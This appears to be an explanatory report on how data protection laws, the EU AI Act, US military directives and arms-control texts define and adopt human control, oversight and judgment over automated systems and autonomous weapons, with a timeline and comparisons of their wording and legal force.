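# Human control over AI in policy texts: how it has been defined, when it was adopted and by whom

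## What policy texts mean by human control, and how to compare them

Human control over AI is the principle that people should decide what automated systems do, or at least be able to change those decisions. Legislators, military departments, diplomats, companies and campaigners have all written versions of it. One of the oldest is in the French data protection law of 1978, and governments were still arguing over another at weapons talks in Geneva in November 2026. The main terms in these texts are "control", "judgment", "oversight" and "involvement". They differ in what the person at the machine has to do, though readers easily take them for synonyms.

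Take a bank that runs loan applications through software. The software scores an applicant and returns a refusal, and an employee sends the letter.

Data protection law uses the term "involvement". Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, so the bank has a reason to show that a person took part. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of European data protection authorities that wrote guidelines on Article 22, does not accept a "token gesture" as involvement. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee only posts the letters, the refusal counts as solely automated.

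The EU AI Act uses the term "oversight", which applies to the system more than to any single decision, such as a refusal of credit. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the rule as it stood on 27 July 2026. The provider of a high-risk system, a class that includes credit scoring, must deliver it so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, spot malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The article does not require anyone to review every application, so a supervisor who understands the scoring, monitors it and can stop it may be enough, even if she never sees a particular applicant's file.

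The US Department of Defense prefers the word "judgment" to "control". Its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes an American delegation's defense of the word at the UN weapons talks. The delegation argued that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each strike the machine recommends may control every aspect of the weapon and still exercise little judgment, whereas a person's judgment can take effect through automation. In the bank example, this means that the credit officer who studied the software, set its threshold and approved its use has exercised judgment, while the employee who clicks "confirm" two hundred times a day has not.

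In its strictest use, "control" means control over each individual case. Article 36, the British campaign group that coined "meaningful human control", wants it over each individual attack. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, points out that this wording implicitly makes people responsible for each such decision. At the bank, the equivalent is that someone decides each application and answers for the result.

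For weapons, whether a policy requires human "control" or "judgment" can determine whether a system is acceptable at all. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) contrasts a remotely operated drone, whose operator may do all the targeting, with an autonomous weapon, whose operator may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. Requiring control over each individual attack would rule out the autonomous weapon, or nearly so, while requiring judgment might allow it if a commander chose the weapon, area and time carefully.

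### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the debate uses a shorter vocabulary, which describes a person's position relative to a decision "loop". Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) set the usual definitions for robotic weapons. If a human is in the loop, the weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. If a human is on the loop, the weapon does both by itself while an operator watches and can override it. If a human is out of the loop, the weapon acts without any human input or interaction. Lawyers also use the terms more loosely. In *The End of the Loop*, a law article about the US Defense Department, DiNapoli (2026) writes that "in the loop" generally conveys some degree of direct human involvement in a process, which might cover even the bank employee with the envelopes.

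Official categories don't match these terms either. Human Rights Watch and IHRC, Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, compared the terms with the American directive (2013). The directive calls an on-the-loop weapon a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system", but its broader term "autonomous weapon system" covers weapons with or without a supervisor. Two governments can therefore disagree about "autonomous weapons" while meaning different weapons.

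The larger weakness is that a person's position in the loop doesn't show whether they can change anything. That depends on time, information and authority. Firlej and Taeihagh illustrate the importance of time with two weapons. People frame the initial selection for both weapons, which then choose the specific target themselves. Nobody can override Weapon A after that. Weapon B's operator can veto the choice but has very little time to do so. By the definitions, the human is out of the loop for A and on it for B, yet the two weapons may behave identically in a fast engagement. Human Rights Watch had already covered this case by defining "fully autonomous weapon" to include weapons with a human on the loop whose supervision is so limited that they are effectively out of it. It cites Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured such weapons, for the view that an override means little if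 the operator is a "rubber stamp". The point is fairly secure because an advocate and an opponent of the weapons agree on it.

Inadequate information is harder to notice than a lack of time or authority. Firlej and Taeihagh cite research in which people over- or underestimated what a machine could do and accepted its wrong decisions. An operator with enough time and full authority may still approve a bad recommendation because nothing on the screen gives her a reason to doubt it.

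Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has tried to turn these ideas into tests that an inspector could apply. As the law firm Burges Salmon summarises the ICO's draft guidance of 2026, the reviewer must look at the decision while it can still change, be able to alter the outcome, have enough training to understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. A&O Shearman, another law firm, reports that the ICO engaged with more than 30 employers about automated recruitment and found that they often relied solely on the tools, without effective human oversight. The ICO's draft impact assessment for the guidance (2026) also cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The employers can't be taken to represent the whole economy, but the findings show that some ordinary workplaces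 have human review in name only.

### Five questions for any text

Since the words alone settle so little, it helps to ask the same things of every text:

1. What must people control: a single decision, a weapon's effects, a system in use, or AI as a whole?
2. Who must control it?
3. When: at design, at activation, during operation or afterwards?
4. To what standard: "meaningful", "appropriate", "effective"?
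5. With what legal force?

Policy texts differ on what humans should control, a question UNIDIR put most clearly by leaving a blank in the phrase "Meaningful Human Control over ______?" Article 36 had earlier specified individual attacks. Others left the object out, and UNIDIR found that the phrase could also mean at least two other things, control over weapon systems or control over their "critical functions", which the International Committee of the Red Cross lists as acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. In practice, people can have one of these kinds of control without another. Under the Hague Convention of 1907, which limited the active life of unanchored sea mines, a navy controls how long its mines are dangerous but not any single explosion. A weapon may also be autonomous in only one function. According to Firlej and Taeihagh, the Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun finds targets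 by itself with motion detectors but doesn't fire by itself. Some texts are concerned with control over much more than a weapon or an attack. In 2010 a group of experts meeting in Berlin warned of losing human control over the conduct of war itself, and some recent texts on the most capable AI systems discuss losing control of the systems altogether.

The human in control could be a designer, programmer, manufacturer, commander or operator, all of whom UNIDIR lists when it asks whose intent would count behind an attack. The AI Act divides the work between the provider, who builds safeguards into the system, and the deployer, who uses it and may have to add others. For remote biometric identification, it also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law may waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work. In road transport,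 the definition can leave out the human. US federal guidance on automated vehicles, which Firlej and Taeihagh examine, proposed adapting the terms for the driver and operator so that they could refer to an automated system. This helps to explain why Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates at the UN weapons talks to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control".

The texts contradict one another on when people should exercise control. Firlej and Taeihagh separate control by design, which people exercise before a weapon engages anything, from the "finger on the button", which lets an operator stop an engagement under way. American military policy relies heavily on design and testing. For decisions about individuals, however, the ICO's draft guidance, according to Inside Privacy, says that building a system does not in itself count as meaningful involvement, because it happens before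 any real decision and can't directly influence a specific outcome. Much of this disagreement depends on what is being controlled. The design stage is too early for someone who cares about each outcome, but it is the best moment for someone who cares about a weapon's general behaviour, because engineers can still test and correct it. The case for control by design is weaker for systems that keep learning in use, since, as Firlej and Taeihagh note, nobody can test those exhaustively. Control can also come after a decision. Where the GDPR permits a solely automated refusal, the applicant may still demand that a person intervene and may contest the outcome, which the target of a strike cannot do.

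The adjectives that set the standard for human control mostly leave open what it requires. UNIDIR calls "meaningful" inherently subjective and suggests it might refer, for example, to a person having enough time to intervene, exercise judgment, override or terminate an attack. Firlej and Taeihagh observe that the American directive never specifies which level of judgment is "appropriate". The AI Act requires that people be able to oversee systems "effectively", but qualifies this with measures "commensurate with the risks" and abilities that are "appropriate and proportionate". UNIDIR defends such vagueness on the grounds that the law of war also works with undefined terms, such as "unnecessary suffering". This defence is reasonable for a treaty, which military lawyers and courts will have to apply case by case, but much weaker for a company's list of principles, which no court may ever have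 to interpret.

*Legal force* can change while the wording stays the same. In September 2026 an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons, adopted a report that refers to "control and human judgment". Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that all 128 parties had agreed. Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct human control, according to a United Nations transcript. Days later, Russia endorsed human control but wanted each state to choose its forms and methods, while Austria wanted negotiations on a protocol to start from the agreed text, according to the automatic transcript headed *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (United Nations). The conference left the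 matter open, giving the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reported.

Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* wrote a test of human involvement into statute but loosened the rule that the test triggers. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that the reform replaced a general prohibition on such decisions, subject to narrow exceptions, with a more permissive regime that includes safeguards.

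### Who writes the texts, and how far they go

Public authors are governments, legislatures, regulators and intergovernmental bodies. Commercial authors are companies and their associations, and civil society covers campaign groups, charities and professional or expert networks. All three types may contribute to one document. When the Article 29 Working Party, a public body, consulted on its draft guidelines in 2017, it received replies from the charity Privacy International (*Comments to the Article 29 Working Party Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, 2017) and the industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2017). The type of author matters because only public authors can impose duties on everyone else. A company can bind itself, and a campaign group can only persuade, though diplomats took up one campaign group's phrase, "meaningful human control", in their speeches within about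 a year. Some authors are hard to classify. UNIDIR, for example, is an autonomous institute inside the United Nations, but it is funded by contributions from governments and foundations, and its papers carry a disclaimer that they don't represent the UN's views. Anyone counting texts by type of author has to decide which type it belongs to.

A text may mention human control, define it or make it binding, and it is easy to confuse the three when counting texts. UNIDIR quotes British policy of the time, which mentions human control without defining it: the "operation of weapon systems will always be under human control". This leaves open whether an operator must approve each attack or whether a reliable design is enough. The Working Party's passage on token gestures is a definition, because a bank could use it to check whether its own procedure passes. Article 14 of the AI Act sets out a fairly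 detailed binding duty.

A binding text does not necessarily define its terms well. The American directive binds the department that issued it but leaves "appropriate" undefined. Human Rights Watch carefully defined what it means for a human to be in, on or out of the loop, but its report is not binding. Counting mentions hides such differences, because the British sentence and Article 14 each count once.

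### Dates

- 1978: France's data protection law restricts decisions that rest on automated processing alone.
- 19 November 2012: Human Rights Watch publishes *Losing Humanity* and calls for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.
- 21 November 2012: The US Department of Defense issues Directive 3000.09, with its "appropriate levels of human judgment".
- 2013: Article 36 puts forward "meaningful human control" over individual attacks.
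- May 2014: CCW states hold their first meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons.
- 2016: The EU adopts the GDPR, including Article 22.
- 2024: The EU adopts the AI Act, including the duty of human oversight in Article 14.
- 5 February 2026: Britain's new rules on automated decisions take effect.
- 4 September 2026: The CCW expert group agrees by consensus on elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons.
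- 21 November 2026: The CCW review conference ends with a two-year mandate to develop that instrument, its legal nature still undecided.

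## Data protection law: a person in the decision, from 1978

France's parliament wrote the oldest of these rules into a law on computers, files and liberties dated 6 January 1978. Most of the law covers who may keep files on people and the new national commission that would supervise them, but Article 2 covers decisions and is strictest on courts. Under the final wording, which appears in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), no court decision involving an assessment of human conduct may have as its basis ("pour fondement") automated processing that defines a person's profile or personality. An administrative or private decision may not have such processing as its only basis ("pour seul fondement"), so a benefits office or an employer could use a computer profile if something else also counted.

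Article 2 restricts what a decision may be based on but doesn't mention a human decision-maker, so readers have to infer that a person must supply the rest of the basis. Article 3 is closer to the modern rules because it gives everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results that an organisation uses against them.

### From "sole basis" to Article 22

Few countries copied France at first. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) lists only Portugal's law of 1991 and Spain's of 1992 as other early examples. The European Commission took up the idea, in similar words, in its 1990 proposal for a data protection directive. People would have a right not to be subject to a decision assessing their conduct which "has as its sole basis" the automatic processing of data defining their profile or personality. The 1992 draft covered only decisions "adversely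 affecting" the person, but the final directive of 1995 dropped that limit. Its Article 15 covered decisions that produce legal effects or significantly affect someone and are "based solely on automated processing of data intended to evaluate certain personal aspects". The examples it gave of these aspects included performance at work, creditworthiness and reliability.

Since 1978, the stricter rule for courts had been dropped and a ban had become a right. Bygrave points out that a member state could comply by letting people object, so that automated decisions went ahead unless someone did. Norway wrote its law that way, while Belgium chose a prohibition.

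The Commission gave two reasons for the rule. In 1990 it wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions about them, which they lose when an institution judges them only by their "data shadow". In 1992 it added the worry that decision-makers may give a machine's result "too much weight" because it looks objective and incontrovertible, and so abdicate their responsibility. For example, the Commission said an employer should not reject an applicant only because of a computerised psychological test. A lender could grant loans on an automatic score, but after a bad score it should not give a final answer until someone had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case.

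Bygrave thought the principle behind Article 15 was important but the article itself was weak. It applied only if there was a decision, the decision had a serious enough effect, the processing was solely automated, and it evaluated personal aspects. He compared the right to a house of cards because it fell if any one of these conditions was missing. Article 15 did not cover a cash machine refusing a withdrawal because the account was empty, since this involved no evaluation of personal aspects, but it would cover a refusal based on an automated analysis of someone's payment history. The word "solely" was the hardest to interpret. Read literally, it would exclude every decision, since people write the programs. Bygrave proposed asking whether a person had actively exercised any real influence on the outcome, and regulators later adopted much the same test.

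The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, replaced the directive. Its Article 22, headed *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, covers automated decisions in general, no longer only those based on processing meant to evaluate personal aspects of someone. The Article 29 Working Party gave fines issued purely on speed camera evidence as an example of automated decisions without profiling. An effect that is not legal must now be "similarly" significant to a legal one. Article 22 kept the exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law, and added one for explicit consent. A company that relies on contract or consent must let people obtain human intervention and contest the decision, whereas the directive mentioned only arrangements for putting one's point of view, as an example of a safeguard. *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*,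 a book chapter that compares Article 22 with the directive's equivalent, considers Article 22 stronger on its face but raises doubts about it.

### What counts as a person taking part

Article 22 is still worded as a right, so the old ambiguity over whether it was a right or a prohibition returned. If it was only a right to object, companies could automate decisions until someone complained. The European Banking Federation preferred that reading. In *Automated individual decision-making and profiling* (2017), its response to the draft guidelines, the federation asked regulators to focus on the "right not to be subject" to such decisions instead of a full prohibition. It also argued that human decisions are often biased and that automation can make them fairer and more accurate. The Working Party rejected the request and read Article 22 as a general prohibition that protects people whether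 or not they act.

The guidelines rule out token gestures and also cover software that in effect only makes a recommendation. If a person weighs other factors before deciding, the decision falls outside Article 22. The company should record in its impact assessment how far people are involved and at what stage, giving inspectors a record to check. The Working Party accepted that volume may justify automation, for example when an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post needs to sift them before anyone reads them.

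The guidelines assumed that one organisation runs the software and takes the decision, but in credit these are often different companies. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay and sells the score to lenders. When a rejected loan applicant demanded an explanation, the agency answered that it only supplied information and that its customers took the decisions. The lender, however, may not know how the score was calculated. The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap on 7 December 2023 by ruling that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It also confirmed that the article contains a prohibition that applies without anyone having to invoke it.

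The judgment shifts attention to the score behind a refusal, so a bank clerk's formal signature no longer keeps the case out of Article 22 if the score settled it in practice. The Court did not specify what counts as "strongly", so lenders and credit agencies still have to argue about how much a person must add to the decision.

Regulators enforce Article 22. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* reports that a European data protection authority imposed a substantial fine on an online platform whose software deactivated accounts when it detected suspected fraud or low customer ratings. No person assessed the cases, and 171 people complained. *Automated Decision-Making* does not name the company, but the facts fit the 825 million euro Uber fine that Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links to Article 22. The platform could still appeal when National Law Review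 described the case, so the reasoning may change.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, as part of its Digital Omnibus package, to rewrite Article 22 as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The list would contain the same three exceptions. The main substantive change would be that a company could call an automated decision "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have taken it. Under the Working Party's test, by contrast, a decision is not necessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists. The AI half of the package became law in July 2026 but did not change Article 22, which Rijo still described as the operative restriction in mid-October.

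### Britain moves the test into statute

Erskine-Fox explains that new Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR from 5 February 2026, without retroactive effect. Article 22A contains the test of "meaningful human involvement", a phrase until then found in guidance. Similar wording applies to the police.

The looser rule that goes with the test lets a company fully automate a significant decision if it tells the person about the decision, hears their representations, gives them access to human intervention and lets them contest the result. Using sensitive data, such as health records, still requires meeting specific conditions, according to the ICO's guidance *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). In recruitment, the ICO says employers may either involve people meaningfully, which takes the decision out of these rules, or automate fully with safeguards.

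Under Article 22, a company that has no exception must give a person a real part in the decision before it takes effect, whereas the British articles let the company decide without one and provide a person afterwards to those who ask. A job applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her, or doesn't think it worth complaining, may then never have a person consider her application, although the duty to inform her should reduce the first problem.

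The details remain unsettled. The ICO's consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that final guidance would follow in the summer and that a statutory code, which courts must take into account, was unlikely to take effect before 2027. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reported that the code was still to come in November. The ICO had meanwhile opened a call for evidence on AI agents, systems that use tools and websites to carry out tasks by themselves. It described human approval of high-risk actions as an emerging approach, and it expects an agent's autonomy to be a deliberate design choice. The old test is hard to apply to agents because it concerns involvement in "the decision", while one outcome may depend on dozens of small steps.

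### Canada's levels

Governments also write rules for their own use of software. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has bound federal departments since 2019, requires more human involvement when a decision has a greater impact. A department answers a questionnaire about a planned system, and the score places the system on one of four impact levels, depending on how serious and how reversible its effects would be. Only systems at Levels I and II may decide without direct human involvement. In the 2021 wording, decisions at Levels III and IV, for "high" and "very high" impact, need "specific human intervention points" along the way, and "the final decision must be made by a human".

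Article 22, by contrast, has a single threshold of significance, and companies can still automate decisions above it on the basis of a contract or the person's consent. Canada's rule has neither exception, and it doesn't require an official to decide trivial cases. Its weakness is the one that concerned the Working Party, since an official who signs whatever the system recommends has, on a literal reading, made the final decision.

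### Whether people can correct the machine

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) asked what such officials achieve. He collected 41 documents on human oversight of public-sector algorithms: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court cases on American risk assessment tools, which predict, for example, whether a defendant will be arrested again. He sorted the documents by the principle each one stressed.

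| What the document stresses | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on decisions taken "solely" by automated means | 20, all laws or bills | GDPR Article 22 |
| Human discretion over the outcome | 14, including all ten on risk assessment tools | Canada's directive |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7, five of them guidance | The Working Party's guidelines |

Green found the documents through searches, academic literature and news stories, so his counts can't show how common each approach is worldwide. The collection does show how far the GDPR's wording spread, since it includes laws or bills with similar restrictions from Brazil, Kenya, Mauritius and Québec.

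Green's case against the first group is mostly legal. In courts and child welfare offices a person already takes the final decision, so a rule about "solely" automated decisions changes nothing. Elsewhere it encourages agencies to have a person approve decisions without properly reviewing them. Twelve of these laws also let people request human intervention after a decision. Green thinks this helps few people, because they must first suffer the harm, know their rights and have the means to use them. Britain's new articles depend heavily on this remedy.

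He argues against human discretion with evidence about how people behave. In automation bias, which psychologists have studied for decades, people either miss a problem because the system raised no alert or follow its advice despite evidence against it. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. In experiments, people also discounted accurate recommendations and relied on inaccurate ones, and were typically wrong when they departed from an algorithm's advice. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

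The evidence on judges is less decisive than the experiments. A judge who detains someone against the software's advice has made a mistake only if release was the better decision, and a detention rate alone isn't enough to establish that. The racial gap at equal scores is much harder to dismiss. Green also reports a finding that goes against his argument. Staff who used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps a Pennsylvania county decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, overrode many of its errors.

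Green is almost as critical of policies that require "meaningful" oversight. They expect reviewers to understand the system and weigh all the relevant information, and he finds both hard to achieve. Explanations can lead people to trust wrong recommendations more, and in one study transparency made it harder for people to detect a model's errors. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Risk scores lead judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight relative to other considerations, often without noticing. Green also complains that no policy defines "meaningful". This is slightly unfair to the Working Party, whose test excludes some reviewers, but neither it nor any other body on his list states how much scrutiny is enough.

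Green concludes from this that human oversight can make bad tools acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016) the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial risk score, when sentencing, but warned them of its possible errors and biases. It upheld the sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that if a score may not change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it may, the court should have addressed its doubts about the score's quality. Oversight also shifts blame to the people using the tool. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man on a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and his commanding officer were disciplined, and the people who had bought the system could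 blame them.

Green would move the burden to institutions. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify its use in writing, based on how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in testing. A well-tested algorithm could largely run a rule-bound decision, while an untrustworthy one should have no part in a decision that needs judgment. For cases in between, the agency would have to show by experiment, with laypeople and then with practitioners, that people make better decisions with the tool than without it. An elected body or the public would then have to approve the plan. Green's model for a city is the surveillance ordinance of Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which departments need the city council's permission.

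Green holds the two remedies to different standards of proof, though. He wants trials to show that human oversight works but does not require the same of public review, although he calls robust public participation an open challenge. He also concedes that better design might improve oversight. In some experiments, it has helped to ask people to decide provisionally before they see the algorithm's suggestion.

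Newer evidence supports his doubts more than his concession. In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published an experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory system as from one designed to be fair. The participants did this kind of work for a living, so the experiment is not open to the objection that laboratory studies of laypeople prove little.

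All this evidence concerns the reason the Commission gave in 1992, that people defer to machines. It bears much less on the reason it gave in 1990, that people should be able to take part in decisions about themselves. For example, a loan officer who predicts defaults less accurately than the software can still listen to an applicant who says the debt on file is her brother's.

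## United States military policy: human judgment instead of human control

The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) adopted its rule on autonomous weapons in November 2012, before any treaty talks on them had begun. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary, issued it as Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The department revised the directive in January 2023. DoD ManTech, its manufacturing technology programme, quoted an official at the time who called the revision "a clarification, not a major change". Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, commented on the revision in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre 2023).

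The directive is an order to the department's own staff, so a defense secretary can rewrite it without Congress. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, and that the government has no equivalent policy for police or border forces.

### Who selects the target

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. Under the 2012 definition, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, an autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a homing missile that a pilot fires at a particular ship, engages only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon, whose operator can intervene to stop it (a "human on the loop"), still counts as autonomous.

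Whether a weapon counts as autonomous doesn't depend on how sophisticated it is. The Phalanx gun, which US warships have carried since 1980, is autonomous when set to find and shoot down incoming missiles by itself. A new missile with far more advanced software is semi-autonomous if a person chooses what it hits.

The central rule in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Because the rule governs design, a commander far from the weapon may supply that judgment. The rule applies to the use of force in general, whereas the "meaningful human control" sought by campaigners applies to each individual attack. A separate paragraph requires the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon to act with appropriate care and in accordance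 with the law of war.

Under the policy, testing must give sufficient confidence that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its engagements within the period and geographic area that the commander and operator intended, and otherwise break off or request more input from the operator. The operator's display must distinguish the operator's actions from the system's, show the system's status, and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The Defense Department's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, add that people must be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

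Suppose the Air Force wants a drone that searches for enemy air defence radars and destroys them without a person approving each strike. Engineers would have to show that it can tell these radars from others and that it stays inside its assigned area. A commander would then check what else in the area emits similar signals, decide whether to use the drone, and set where and when it could operate. An operator would launch it. Nobody would look at a particular radar before the drone struck it, but the directive allows the commander's earlier decision to count as the human judgment.

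### Two approvals and four exemptions

The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for research and engineering must all approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development. Before the military fields it, the first two must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. The weapon must go through both steps again if a change to its algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected opposition takes it outside what the officials approved.

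Four groups of weapons skip this senior review and go through the ordinary procurement process:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with personnel, or platforms with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, provided they select only objects, which the directive calls "materiel", as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again only against objects;
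- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was not in the 2012 policy. It matters more as the number of drones grows, because a machine may now defend a drone without the senior review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

This procedure does not forbid any weapon. Officials may approve even an unsupervised weapon that targets people, though it qualifies for no exemption and so needs both sets of approvals. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that, contrary to some news reports, American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, and that some senior leaders have said the country may have to develop them if its competitors do. The 2023 directive does not cover mines, unguided munitions or cyber capabilities, which the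 Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) had also excluded.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive facilitates continued development and acquisition of autonomous weapons, so long as the department follows existing law, its own procedures and its ethical principles. This is a fair description that the department would be unlikely to dispute. The two disagree about whether a review is an adequate substitute for a ban. A review can stop a bad weapon, but the reviewers work for the department that wants to acquire it.

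### Why "judgment", and why critics want more

The American case against "control" starts from the law of war, which imposes duties on people. A commander must distinguish civilians from fighters, refrain from an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive, and take precautions. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* concludes that a weapon, as an object, cannot have such obligations and does not need to make legal determinations, but the person who uses it must comply with the law. An artillery crew cannot control a shell after firing it, and nobody considers artillery unlawful for that reason. On this view, the legal question is whether the decision to fire was sound given what the commander knew.

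In a 2018 working paper for the Geneva weapons talks, the United States argued that the aim is for the weapon to carry out the commander's intention, and that no single level of human judgment suits every context, since computers perform some functions better than people. More manual control may even defeat the commander's intention. For example, if a ship's crew had to approve every shot at a salvo of missiles, some of the missiles would get through. For the same reason, the United States has people do much of their part during design, testing, training and the preparation of orders, when they have time to think.

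This argument works well against anyone who takes "control" to mean steering, but it is less convincing for weapons that select targets. An artillery crew knows where the shell will land, within a known margin of error, while the commander of the radar-hunting drone knows only a type of target, an area and a period. That may be nearly as good as choosing the target if the drone searches a patch of desert for twenty minutes. If it may search a populated province for a week, the commander has judged very little about any particular strike. The directive sets no limit on the area or the period.

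Critics therefore concentrate on the word "appropriate". The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, found that the 2023 revision again did not clarify the term. Human Rights Watch called this a missed opportunity, though it credited the directive with recognising the value of human judgment. The directive does set some minimum, despite claims that it sets none, since a weapon that ignored its assigned area or could not be switched off would fail the design requirements. But a weapon could meet all of them without a person ever assessing an individual target.

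The department argues that a ship's gun and a drone over a city need different levels of human judgment, so any general minimum would be wrong for one of them. That argument better supports setting several minimums than setting none. The exemptions already group weapons by target, place and supervision, and the drafters could have set a minimum for each group.

### Nuclear weapons: "human control" accepted

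The United States has used the word "control" for nuclear weapons, though it avoids the word elsewhere. In a 2022 joint paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it committed with Britain and France to maintain "human control and involvement" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Pentagon's *Nuclear Posture Review* of the same year committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use.

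On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and, according to the White House, affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was China's first leader-level statement with the United States on the subject. Its wording is narrower than the 2022 US commitment, which also covered "informing" the decision. Informing includes the warning data and analysis that reach the president, where AI is likely to appear first. The Lima statement covers only the decision itself, so a president who acted on a false alarm from an automated system would still comply with it.

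In the defense authorisation act of December 2024, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. The act sets no penalty for violating this policy, and the phrase "positive human actions" emphasises carrying out the decision more than the information the president bases it on.

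The framework issued with Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop for nuclear decisions. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Donald Trump issued on 5 June, rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which seems to include the framework. The statutory policy survives because a president cannot rescind an act of Congress by memorandum.

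The United States may have found human control easier to accept for nuclear weapons because it would change almost nothing. Only the president can order a nuclear launch, and nobody in the military argues that software should do it. In conventional war, requiring human control over each use of force would affect weapons that the Navy already relies on. The nuclear commitments show that the United States does not object in principle to the word "control".

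### Declarations and summits

The United States also promoted its approach abroad through non-binding texts. It released its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 at the first REAIM summit, part of a series on responsible military AI started by the Netherlands and South Korea. The February version repeated the commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, but the revised version of November 2023, which other states then endorsed, left it out.

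| Text | Wording on the role of people | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, revised November 2023 | Use "within a responsible human chain of command and control" | 58 states by late 2024, including the US but not China or Russia |
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023: *Call to Action* | "Human oversight", given people's limited time and capacities | Nearly 60 states, including the US and China |
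| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024: *Blueprint for Action* | "Appropriate human involvement", with measures on "human judgment and control over the use of force" | About 60 states, including the US but not China |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026: *Pathways to Action* | Human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and clear chains of command | 35 of the 85 states present, without the US or China |

In the Political Declaration, "control" is part of the military phrase "command and control", which means authority over one's forces and has little to do with controlling a weapon. The declaration also asks states to have senior officials oversee high-consequence systems, train personnel to guard against automation bias, and build in the ability to deactivate a system. These three measures resemble provisions of Directive 3000.09, and an endorsing state could follow them and still have fully autonomous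 weapons.

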